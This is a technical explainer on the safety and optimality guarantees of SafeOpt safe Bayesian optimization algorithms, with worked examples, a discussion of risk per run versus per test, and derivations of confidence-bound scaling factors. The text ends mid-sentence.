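# What the safety and optimality guarantees of SafeOpt algorithms promise

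## What do SafeOpt algorithms do, and what does their main theorem say?

SafeOpt is an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system by trying settings one at a time, under the rule that no trial may fall below a fixed level of safety. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, with medical treatment, recommender systems and robot control in mind. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, a group of methods that fit a statistical model to the measurements so far and use it to choose the next one. Engineers use these methods when each measurement takes time, costs money or wears out equipment, and when nobody can write down a formula for the outcome. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer will try very poor settings to gain information, whereas SafeOpt tries only settings that earlier measurements, together with some assumptions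 about the system, have shown to be safe.

Engineers have since run SafeOpt and its variants on real machines, including quadrotors (small aircraft with four rotors), rotational drives, a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm, and legged robots (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*). They have also used them for automated deep brain stimulation (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*).

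### The problem

Electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, one of the test cases in Sui and colleagues' 2015 paper, illustrates the problem. Surgeons implant an array of electrodes over the cord, and a therapist chooses which positions serve as cathode and anode. Some choices produce strong activity in the leg muscles and help recovery, while others set recovery back and often cause pain. Sui and colleagues used records of 351 stimulations in rats, covering 126 configurations. They treated each configuration as a point in a four-dimensional space and the muscle response as the value to maximize. Similar configurations tend to produce similar responses, so a cautious therapist could begin with a configuration that has proved harmless and gradually try others near it.

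A SafeOpt algorithm searches a finite set D of settings, each of which has a value given by an unknown function f. At step t, the algorithm picks a setting xₜ and receives a measurement yₜ = f(xₜ) + nₜ, where nₜ is random noise. It aims to find a setting with the largest possible value of f, while satisfying f(xₜ) ≥ h at every step, where h is a safety threshold that the user fixes in advance. The threshold applies to the noise-free value f(xₜ), so a single measurement above or below h does not establish whether a setting is safe.

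In this original form, the same function is both the objective and the measure of safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) applies the problem to quadrotors. A setting is then a choice of controller parameters, its value can be the negative of the tracking error over a test flight, and a value below the threshold may mean a damaged aircraft.

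The search cannot start safely without any prior knowledge, so the user supplies a seed set S₀ of settings already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that engineers can often get such settings from a simulation or from experience, though they usually perform poorly. Poor performance is acceptable here because the seed set only has to provide a place to start.

If a robot's fall only spoils one trial, a method that allows a few falls can explore less cautiously and may end with a better controller, as Fiedler and colleagues observe. SafeOpt is meant for the harder case, in which the user wants no safety violations at any point in the search.

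### From measurements to intervals

To judge a setting that nobody has tried, the algorithm needs some link between its value and the values at other settings. The kernel k(x, x′) supplies this link: it is a function that gives the assumed covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−d(x, x′)² / (2l²)),

where d is the distance between the settings and l is a lengthscale that the user chooses or estimates. Take as a small running example a dial with eleven positions, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and a lengthscale of 0.5. Neighboring positions then have a kernel value of 0.98, positions half a dial apart 0.61, and the two ends of the dial 0.14.

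A Gaussian process (GP) treats the values of f at all settings as jointly normal random variables with this covariance and, before any data, mean zero. Measurements then change the mean and the variance at every setting. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, whose analysis SafeOpt builds on, give the result after t measurements as

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

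σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

Here yₜ is the list of measurements, Kₜ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured settings, kₜ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each measured setting, and I is the identity matrix. Without an index, σ² is the variance of the noise, while σₜ(x) is the model's remaining standard deviation at x. The prediction μₜ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. The model's variance at x is k(x, x) minus the part that the data explain. Its formula doesn't contain yₜ, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values.

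From the prediction the algorithm builds a confidence interval, μₜ(x) ± √β σₜ(x). The scaling factor √β sets how cautious the interval is. Suppose that position 0 on the dial is the only seed, that the noise variance is 0.01, that √β equals 2, and that the first measurement, at position 0, returns 1.0. The formulas then give these values:

| Position | Prediction μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower end | Upper end | Width |
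|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.29 | 1.94 | 2.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.66 | 2.10 | 2.77 |

One measurement pins down position 0 fairly well and says less and less about positions farther away.

The factor of 2 is only for illustration. The theorem requires a factor large enough for the intervals to contain f at every setting and every step, and no such factor exists for a completely arbitrary f. Using a GP does not guarantee one either, because the theorem treats f as a fixed function rather than a random draw. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how rough f can be relative to the kernel.

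The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel supplies the measure of roughness. It is a space of functions whose basic members are weighted sums of kernel curves, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the norm of such a sum follows from its weights:

‖f‖ₖ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

On the dial, the smoothest function that equals 1 at both position 0 and position 0.3 has norm 1.04. If the function must instead drop to −1 at position 0.3, the smoothest one has norm 3.48, because so steep a drop requires two large kernel curves of opposite sign. A norm bound B is the user's claim that ‖f‖ₖ is at most B. It excludes functions that vary more sharply than expected under the kernel, and the same B excludes different functions if the kernel or the lengthscale changes.

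A second limit concerns slope alone. The function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of settings. With L = 2, two positions that lie 0.3 apart can differ in value by at most 0.6. The two limits are related: for common smooth kernels such as the squared exponential, a function with finite norm is automatically Lipschitz continuous for some L. The algorithm, however, needs an actual number for L, and the user has to provide it.

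The last ingredient is the information gain, which measures how much a set A of measurements can reveal about f under the GP model. Srinivas and colleagues write it as

I(A) = ½ log det(I + σ⁻² K_A),

where K_A is the table of kernel values between the measured settings and the logarithm is the natural one. The quantity γₜ is the largest value of I(A) that any choice of up to t measurements can reach. With the numbers of the dial, a first measurement yields 2.31 units. A second one at the same position adds only 0.34, since it does little more than average out noise, whereas a second one at position 0.3 adds 1.73. If the kernel ties distant settings closely together, new measurements soon have little left to add and γₜ grows slowly. A kernel that leaves settings nearly independent makes γₜ grow fast. The theorem uses γₜ twice, once in the scaling factor √β and once in the count of measurements.

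### One round of the algorithm

The inputs are the set D, the kernel, the noise variance, L, S₀, h and a rule for √β. Before the first measurement, the algorithm assigns each seed the interval from h to infinity, to record that it is safe, and every other setting the whole real line. The certified set at this point is the seed set, so the algorithm always tests a seed first. Each round then follows the same steps.

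First the algorithm updates the intervals. It computes the new GP interval for every setting and keeps only the part that overlaps with the interval from the round before:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ [μₜ₋₁(x) ± √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)].

The interval Cₜ(x) has lower end ℓₜ(x), upper end uₜ(x) and width wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x). Because Cₜ(x) is formed by intersection, its lower end never falls and its upper end never rises. A setting classified as safe therefore stays classified as safe, even if a later GP fit alone would be less favorable.

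Next comes the safe set Sₜ. A setting x′ enters it if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This Lipschitz rule takes the lowest value that the interval allows at x, subtracts the largest possible drop between x and x′, and checks whether the result still meets the threshold. On the dial, let the threshold h be 0 and the slope limit L be 2. The lower end of the interval at position 0 is 0.79, and falling from there to 0 would take a distance of just under 0.4, so positions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become safe. Position 0.3 qualifies even though the GP's own interval there reaches down to −0.29, because the rule guarantees a value of at least 0.79 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.19.

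The algorithm then marks the settings in Sₜ that are worth testing, which are those that might enlarge the safe set (the expanders Gₜ) and those that might be the best in it (the maximizers Mₜ). A setting x belongs to Gₜ if uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside Sₜ, meaning that x′ could be certified as safe if the value at x turned out to be as high as uₜ(x). A setting belongs to Mₜ if its upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in Sₜ. All four safe positions on the dial meet both conditions after the first measurement.

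The algorithm now tests the setting with the widest interval in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ. On the dial, this is position 0.3, where the interval is 2.22 wide. This is typical of early tests. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the algorithm explores almost exclusively at first, because the most uncertain points usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. They add that it later switches back and forth between expanders and maximizers.

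Suppose the test at position 0.3 returns 1.5. The interval there shrinks to between 1.28 and 1.68. The lower end of 1.28 certifies every position within a distance of 0.64 as safe, which extends the safe set to position 0.9. The algorithm no longer considers testing position 0. The interval there has an upper end of 1.19, which is below 1.28, so position 0 cannot be the best setting. Even a value of 1.19 there would not certify position 1.0, the only position still outside the safe set. The algorithm next tests position 0.9, which has the widest remaining interval.

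When the user stops the search, SafeOpt recommends the setting in Sₜ whose interval has the highest lower end, x̂ₜ = argmax ℓₜ(x). After two measurements on the dial, that is position 0.3. This rule compares settings by the worst case their intervals allow, so a high forecast is not enough if it is very uncertain.

A simpler alternative to testing the setting with the widest interval is to test the one with the highest upper end, as the usual Bayesian optimizer of this type, GP-UCB, does, but only within the safe set. Sui and colleagues called this variant Safe-UCB and in 2015 compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50 by 50 grid, with 100 seeds per function and 100 steps per run. Both methods very rarely tested anything below the threshold. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes ignored unpromising points at the edge of the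 safe set and so never discovered what lay beyond them. On the rat data, plain GP-UCB violated the threshold rather quickly, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely covered a large part of what was reachable. These runs show how the selection rule behaves, but they are weak evidence for the theorem's constants. The paper does not report the exact experimental settings, and Fiedler and colleagues infer from its descriptions that the experiments used some heuristic instead of the prescribed scaling factor.

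Later SafeOpt algorithms keep the general pattern and change its parts. SafeOpt-MC, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, allows several separate safety constraints. StageOpt (2018) runs expansion and optimization in separate phases. *GoSafeOpt*, by Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023), addresses global optimization of dynamical systems. Fiedler and colleagues used sharper confidence intervals in Real-β-SafeOpt and removed the norm bound from the safety argument in LoSBO. More recent variants include the algorithms in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026).

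### Theorem 1

The main theorem of Sui and colleagues rests on the following assumptions:

- The function f is Lipschitz continuous with the constant L that the algorithm uses.
- The RKHS norm of f is at most B. (The 2015 paper uses the letter B for a bound on the squared norm.)
- The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds a fixed bound.
- The seed set is not empty, and f(x) ≥ h holds for every setting in it.
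- The scaling factor √βₜ has the value that a lemma in the same paper prescribes on the basis of B, δ and γₜ.

Choose any accuracy ε > 0 and any failure probability δ between 0 and 1. Let t* be the smallest positive integer that satisfies

t* / (β γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², with C₁ = 8 / log(1 + σ⁻²),

where β is the square of the scaling factor, β and γ both have their values at step t*, and σ² is the noise variance. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements hold together:

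- Safety: f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1.
- Optimality: f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

The benchmark f*_ε is the largest value of f on the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀), which contains the settings one could certify step by step from the seed if one knew f to within ε on the certified part. This benchmark can be smaller than the largest value of f on all of D. The size of the reachable set when ε = 0, meaning one knows f exactly on the certified part, is |R̄₀(S₀)|.

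The safety and optimality guarantees share a single failure probability δ, so the chance of an unsafe test, a poor recommendation, or both is at most δ. They can share it because both guarantees hold whenever every confidence interval contains the true value at every step.

Beyond that event, the two statements depend on different conditions. Safety requires a valid L, safe seeds and testing only inside Sₜ. It does not depend on which safe setting the algorithm picks, so Safe-UCB, which can get stuck, would have the same safety guarantee. The safety proof for the recent algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* likewise relies only on sampling within the safe set. The algorithm uses the sets Gₜ and Mₜ and chooses the widest interval to obtain the second statement, the optimality guarantee.

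The right-hand side of the condition on t* grows with the number of settings that the search may have to certify and with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. The constant C₁ depends on the noise variance and is about 1.7 for a variance of 0.01 and about 11.5 for a variance of 1. It comes from Srinivas and colleagues, who assume a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1, so a user with a differently scaled kernel has to rescale the function and the noise before applying the formula.

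The algorithm does not take the accuracy ε as an input, but the user can use ε to decide when to stop. Once the widest interval in Gₜ ∪ Mₜ is no wider than ε, the recommended setting is within ε of the benchmark with the same high probability, so the user can stop without computing t*.

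## What does "safe with probability 1 − δ" mean for a whole run?

The probability in Theorem 1 covers the whole run, even if the run never ends. With δ = 0.01, the chance that the run includes at least one unsafe test is at most 1%. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% limit on the risk of each test.

### One event covers every interval

Let A be the event that

f(x) ∈ Cₜ(x) for every setting x in D and every step t ≥ 1.

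The lemma behind Theorem 1 shows that A holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever A holds, the rest of the theorem follows with certainty.

The lemma in Sui and colleagues' paper is somewhat ambiguous because it puts "for all" steps and settings before the probability. A reader could take it as a separate statement about each interval, in which case 100 steps on the dial would give 1,100 intervals, each with its own chance of missing f. The proof requires the stronger reading, that all the intervals contain f at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues make this explicit by adding the word "jointly".

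If A occurs, no test is ever unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove this by induction, and for a single function the argument fits in three lines:

1. Every setting in S₀ is safe, by assumption.
2. Suppose every setting in Sₜ₋₁ is safe, and take any x′ in Sₜ. Some x in Sₜ₋₁ then satisfies h ≤ ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′).
3. Every setting in Sₜ is therefore safe, and the algorithm tests only settings in Sₜ.

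In line 2, the first inequality holds because x′ passed the Lipschitz rule, the second because the interval at x contains f(x), and the third because f cannot fall faster than L allows.

Line 2 requires only that the interval for x is correct, not that x is safe. The safety of the seeds matters earlier, because the starting interval from h to infinity is already wrong for an unsafe seed, so A cannot occur.

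The argument also uses only the lower ends of the intervals. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lower bound lies at or below f at every setting and every step. A wrong upper end can lead to poor choices of tests and a poor final recommendation, but it cannot cause an unsafe setting to be certified as safe.

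If A fails, the theorem guarantees neither safety nor a good recommendation, but the run may still go well. Suppose the true value at position 0 on the dial is 0.55 and an unusually large noise term of 0.45 produced the reading of 1.0. The interval from 0.79 to 1.19 then misses the true value, and the algorithm relies on this interval when it tests position 0.3. If f falls at the full slope of 2, its value there is −0.05 and the test is unsafe, but if f falls at a slope of 0.5, the value is 0.40 and the test is safe. So δ is an upper limit on the chance of a violation, and the actual chance may be much smaller.

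Later measurements cannot correct the mistake, because the lower end of an interval never falls. If they move the whole GP interval at position 0 below 0.79, its intersection with the old interval is empty. SafeOpt's pseudocode has no rule for that case, but a user who sees an empty interval knows that A has failed and can stop the run.

### Risk per run and risk per test

The table shows how a 1% risk per test adds up if the tests fail independently, and how small the risk per test must be to keep the whole run's risk at 5%.

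| Tests in the run | Chance of at least one violation at 1% per test | Risk per test that keeps the run at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.01% |

The middle column gives 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column divides 5% by the number of tests and relies on the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The union bound doesn't require independence, and the tests in a SafeOpt run are far from independent because each interval depends on the same earlier readings. Without independence, a 1% risk per test over 100 tests can give a risk for the run anywhere from 1%, if all the failures coincide, to 100%, if no two of them do.

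If a run has no set end, the risk allowed for each test has to shrink as the run goes on, because any fixed risk, however small, would eventually add up to more than δ. For example, one of the bounds by Srinivas and colleagues allows test number t a risk proportional to 1/t². The limit δ then applies to the whole run, whether it has 10 tests or 10,000, and the user can decide whether to stop or continue after looking at the data.

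In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a strategy by trial and error, a limit on the probability of any unsafe state during a run is called a joint chance constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these constraints are hard to handle directly, so most work uses approximations or extra assumptions. One approach uses a stricter constraint that limits the sum of the probabilities of an unsafe state at each step, which is safe but more cautious than necessary.

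Practical versions of SafeOpt often offer a safety guarantee for each test rather than for the whole run. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a constant scaling factor roughly corresponds to limiting the failure probability per iteration, and they used √β = 2 on their quadrotor. Under the GP model, a value has a 2.3% probability of lying more than two standard deviations below its prediction. If 30 independent tests each used a setting whose lower confidence bound only just met the threshold, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. Their first experiment had no violations in 30 flights, but many of those flights were probably well inside the safe region, where the risk is much lower, so the result is weak evidence about which kind of guarantee the constant factor provides.

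The guarantee of the recent algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* also applies to each step separately. At each step, the algorithm draws many random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at every setting as the bounds. With confidence 1 − κ over the random draws, these bounds contain the unknown function at all settings at once with probability 1 − ν. By the union bound, a user who wants at most a 5% chance that the bounds fail at any point in 20 tests has to choose κ and ν that add up to no more than 0.25%.

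*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of unsafe tests stays at or below a tolerated rate α. If α is 5%, five unsafe tests out of 100 are within the guarantee. That may suit a recommender system, but it is of little use for a quadrotor that breaks on its first crash.

Even SafeOpt's joint guarantee covers only one run. A company that tunes 20 robots separately, each with δ = 0.05, could face a 64% chance of at least one unsafe test, if the runs are independent and each has the full 5% chance of one. To keep the overall chance at 5%, it would have to set δ to 0.0025 for each robot.

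### Chance in the noise or chance in the function

Theorem 1 treats f as fixed, so the probability is only over the process that generates the data, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, which here means the measurement noise. If an engineer repeated the entire search 1,000 times on the same robot, with the same seeds and fresh noise each time, the expected number of runs with an unsafe test would be at most 10 for δ = 0.01.

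This is a frequentist guarantee, and it holds separately for each function that meets the assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it holds even if an adversary chooses f, provided the norm of f stays within the bound. In their formula for the scaling factor, δ appears only in a term multiplied by the noise level, so δ would have no effect if measurements were noiseless.

A Bayesian guarantee treats f as random. Srinivas and colleagues prove one of their GP-UCB theorems in this form, for a function drawn from the GP, and a safety guarantee can take the same form. The engineer's 1,000 runs then involve 1,000 different functions. A 99% Bayesian guarantee can hold even if 1% of the functions cause a violation in every run, as long as the others never do, so it doesn't protect someone whose robot has one of those functions.

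Whether a guarantee is Bayesian or frequentist also affects how to read experiments. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a GP and pooled the results, which comes closer to testing the Bayesian guarantee. A frequentist guarantee has to hold even for the worst function. Fiedler and colleagues did 10,000 runs on each of their 100 functions. With a constant factor of 2, an average of 3.95% of runs were unsafe, but the share was 28.62% for the worst function.

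The frequentist promise does not contain the Bayesian one, because it covers only functions with a norm of at most B, and draws from the GP often exceed such a bound. On a finite set of settings, the average squared norm of a draw equals the number of settings. For the eleven positions of the dial, this gives a typical norm of about 3.3, and a bound of B = 2 would cover only about 3% of the draws. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* treats the unknown function as random and gives up worst-case guarantees. In exchange, the user can describe the function with any model that produces samples, including models with sudden jumps.

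The frequentist 1 − δ describes the procedure before it starts, not the probability that the 31st test will be safe after 30 readings. A Bayesian model can supply that probability if the user trusts its prior. δ also doesn't include doubt about the assumptions. If δ = 0.01, an engineer who is 90% sure that B and L are large enough, and sure of everything else, can count on a safe run with a probability of only 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

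### What the guarantee leaves out

Noise can push the reading of a safe setting below the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues describe noise that is either +b or −b with equal probability. If b is 0.1 and the threshold is 0, a setting with a true value of 0.05 is safe, but half of its readings will be −0.05. Such tests are common, because the edge of the safe set often lies where the true value is close to the threshold. After ten of them, the chance of at least one apparent violation is 99.9%. If a reading below the threshold triggers an emergency stop, the user will almost certainly interrupt a safe run.

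Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm LoSBO subtracts a bound b on the noise from each reading in its safety rule. They suggest subtracting 2b instead, so that any newly certified setting has a true value of at least h + b and no reading there can fall below the safety threshold h. This makes the safe set smaller, and they leave the choice to the practitioner. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so a margin can make false alarms rare but cannot rule them out. Noise can also make an unsafe setting look safe. A setting with a true value of −0.05 gives a reading of +0.05 half the time, so a record with no low readings does not prove that every test was safe.

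The theorem also doesn't limit how bad a violation can be. By the induction argument, if the lower end of the interval at x exceeds f(x) by e, and L is correct, then a setting certified from x has a value of at least h − e. In the failed dial example, e was 0.24, so the value at position 0.3 could not have been below −0.24. But once A has failed, the theorem gives no bound on e. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) bounds the sum of all shortfalls below the threshold with high probability. However, its algorithm judges safety by the upper end of the interval, so it accepts some violations to search faster.

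The algorithm does not check that the seed set is safe. Sui and colleagues introduce it as a set with at least one safe setting, but their theorem assumes that every setting in it is safe, and the proof needs this. If a seed looked safe in one earlier trial, the only evidence for it is a noisy measurement, and δ does not include the chance that the seed is unsafe.

Finally, f must stay the same throughout the run. A quadrotor's behavior can change with its battery level or the weather, so a safe setting may become unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues add such conditions to the model as contexts, which are inputs the algorithm can observe but not choose. They assume that every context that occurs has at least one certified setting; if one doesn't, the algorithm can stop and ask an expert. Their version computes the information gain across all contexts and uses a single δ for all of them. If each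 context had its own search instead, ten searches with δ = 0.01 could have a combined risk of up to 10%. The guarantee doesn't cover changes that nobody measures, such as the slow wear of a motor.

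## Where does the probability 1 − δ come from?

The probability in Theorem 1 depends on the scaling factor √β, which must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ √βₜ σₜ₋₁(x) for every setting x in D and every step t ≥ 1.

Statisticians call this a uniform confidence bound. Researchers have proved it with several formulas for √β. In one typical example, the oldest gives 366 and a later one gives 2.4.

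### Why two standard deviations are not enough

If f is a random draw from the GP, the band μ ± 2σ contains its value at any one setting and step with a probability of about 95%. SafeOpt's guarantees require the bands to contain f at every setting and every step simultaneously, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The band has to contain f at all settings at once. If the errors at the dial's eleven positions were independent, it would do so only about 60% of the time. The errors at neighboring positions are correlated, so the true probability is higher, but it is still below 95%.

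The bound also has to hold at all steps. Suppose the algorithm measures one setting repeatedly. The average reading approaches the true value, and σ shrinks at about the same rate. But if the measurements never stop, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the error will at some point exceed two standard deviations, or three, or ten. A constant √β therefore cannot satisfy the uniform bound in an endless run with ordinary random noise, although the error may take a very long time to exceed the bound.

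The algorithm also chooses its own data, which can bias its estimates. Suppose that the true value of a setting is 0 and the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. An algorithm measures the setting once, stops measuring it if the reading is negative, and otherwise measures it again and averages the two readings. The final estimate is −0.1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 0.1 a quarter of the time. Its mean is −0.025, even though each reading is unbiased. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) proves a simpler bound for independent noise and settings fixed in advance. SafeOpt cannot use this bound because it picks each setting in response to earlier readings.

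A fixed f can lie outside the band even without noise. Before the first measurement, the band on the dial runs from −2 to 2 at every position. The function f(x) = 3k(x, 0) has a norm of 3 and equals 3 at position 0, so it is certain to lie outside the band there. √β therefore has to include the norm bound B.

### The easier case of a random function

If f really is a draw from the GP and the noise is normal with known variance, a short argument is enough. Srinivas and colleagues show that on a finite set D one can use

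βₜ = 2 ln(|D| π² t² / (6δ)).

Given the readings so far, f(x) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no matter how the algorithm chose its settings. A union bound over the |D| settings and all the steps then gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that every interval contains the true value. For the dial, with t = 10 and δ = 0.05, this requires √β = 4.6. In their simulations, Srinivas and colleagues found that GP-UCB worked better with β five times smaller, which makes the intervals about 2.2 times narrower. But they were aiming for fast optimization, and an optimizer without safety constraints can tolerate a few wrong intervals.

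A fixed f has no such distribution, so Theorem 1 needs a different argument. All the formulas below deal with this harder case.

### The first bound for a fixed function

Sui and colleagues took their scaling factor from another theorem by Srinivas and colleagues:

βₜ = 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ).

The 1 − δ guarantee relies on Theorem 1's assumption that the noise is bounded, and the user must enter the square of that bound as the noise variance in the GP formulas.

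The proof covers all settings at once by bounding a single number. After each step, Srinivas and colleagues define a new norm whose square is the squared RKHS norm plus a term equal to the sum of the squared function values at the measured settings divided by the noise variance. The error at any x is at most σ(x) times this norm of the error function μ − f. If the norm stays below √β, every interval is correct, whatever the size of D.

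Srinivas and colleagues then have to show that the norm stays small at every step. Its growth depends on a sum of noise terms, each multiplied by a weight that is fixed before the noise arrives. Such a sum is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability that a martingale drifts far when its steps are bounded and the sum of their variances is small. Srinivas and colleagues apply it separately for each run length T, allow a failure probability of δ/T² each time, and add up these probabilities.

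The large constants come from generous rounding in this proof. For t = 10, δ = 0.05, γ = 3 and B = 2, the formula gives

√β = √(8 + 300 × 3 × 5.298³) ≈ 366.

The inequalities the proof needs contain the logarithm of T²/δ, not the cube of that logarithm. They therefore already hold at a factor of about 57, which would still be too large for most uses.

### Sub-Gaussian noise and a much smaller factor

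Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced bounded noise with a weaker assumption. Noise is R-sub-Gaussian if

E[exp(s εₜ) | past] ≤ exp(s² R² / 2) for every real number s,

where εₜ is the noise at step t. Large noise values must then be at least as rare as they are for a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Normal noise with that standard deviation meets the condition, and so does any noise that has mean zero and stays between −R and R. Their scaling factor is

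√βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With R = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, taking 3 for the information gain, this gives

√β = 2 + 0.1 × √(2 × (3 + 1 + 2.996)) ≈ 2.4.

The drop from 366 to 2.4 exaggerates the improvement because the two formulas multiply different standard deviations. Let λ be the noise variance that the user enters in the GP formulas, as distinct from R, which describes the real noise. In this example, the bounded-noise formula requires λ = 0.01, while Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of steps. The second value is slightly above 1 even if the real noise is tiny, so the GP treats each reading as very unreliable. After one measurement at a setting with k(x, x) = 1, σ there is 0.10 with λ = 0.01 and 0.74 with λ = 1.2.

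The information gain also depends on λ, so γ cannot be 3 in both formulas if the kernel is the same. With λ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1, ten measurements of a single setting already give an information gain of 3.45, which is more than 3.

Chowdhury and Gopalan set λ to R² in their experiments and kept the same factor, but their theorem does not cover this combination when R² is below 1. A user who copies the factor into a GP with a small λ gets intervals that are too narrow.

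### One martingale for all steps

The factor shrinks so much because a different proof handles all steps together. This proof works for any λ > 0 and has five stages.

1. Split the error at x into two parts. One part comes from the GP pulling its prediction toward zero, and it is at most B σₜ(x). The other comes from noise and is at most Nₜ σₜ(x)/√λ, where

   Nₜ² = εₜᵀ Kₜ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ εₜ

   and εₜ here is the list of all t noise terms. Nₜ does not depend on x, so a limit on Nₜ covers all settings.

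2. Pick any function g and imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets on the noise. After t steps the gambler has

   Mₜ(g) = exp( Σₛ g(xₛ) εₛ / R − ½ Σₛ g(xₛ)² ).

The sub-Gaussian condition ensures that this amount never grows on average. This holds however the algorithm chooses xₛ, as long as it does so before the noise εₛ occurs.

3. Nobody knows in advance which g would win the most, so average the gambler's money over all functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k/λ. The integral has an exact solution:

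   Mₜ = det(I + Kₜ/λ)^(−1/2) · exp( Nₜ² / (2R²) ).

   The average also starts at 1 and never grows on average.

4. Apply Ville's inequality. A nonnegative process that starts at 1 and never grows on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 dollars, however long the game lasts.

5. Solve Mₜ < 1/δ for Nₜ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

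   Nₜ < R √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

If the algorithm measures only one setting, with k(x, x) = 1, then Nₜ is the absolute value of the summed noise divided by √(t + λ), and the determinant is 1 + t/λ. The limit on Nₜ then grows like the square root of ln t, which is fast enough to satisfy the law of the iterated logarithm.

Probabilists call such a bound self-normalized because it divides the accumulated noise by a quantity computed from the same run. Ville's inequality applies to all steps at once, so this proof need not split δ among infinitely many steps.

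Chowdhury and Gopalan thought the standard averaging step in this argument could not be used in infinitely many dimensions, so they added a second average over sequences of numbers. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas gave a simpler proof in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023), using the finite-dimensional result and a truncation. They also pointed out that Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis already contained an essentially equivalent bound, which central papers on the subject had not cited.

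### A factor computed from the data

Putting the two parts of the error back together gives the determinant formula:

√βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ₋₁/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain of the measurements actually taken. Replacing it with 2γₜ₋₁ gives a valid but larger factor. The determinant formula depends only on the kernel, λ and the list of tested settings, so a computer can evaluate it at each step, even for a custom kernel whose γ nobody has worked out. However, the user cannot know the factor before the run. SafeOpt needs it only one step at a time, but forecasting the number of tests still requires γ.

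Two misprints or omissions can mislead someone who implements this formula. Fiedler and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, derive it from the thesis and write it as

B + (R/√λ) √( 2 ln( (1/δ) det(I + Kₜ/λ)^(1/2) ) ).

At least one circulating copy of the paper omits the power ½ on the determinant. The power should be there, because the paper's next formula is correct only with it, the theorem by Whitehouse and colleagues includes it, and the averaging step above produces it. Omitting it makes the intervals wider than necessary, which slows the algorithm but does not make it less safe.

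The other discrepancy is more serious. The 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues gives the factor as

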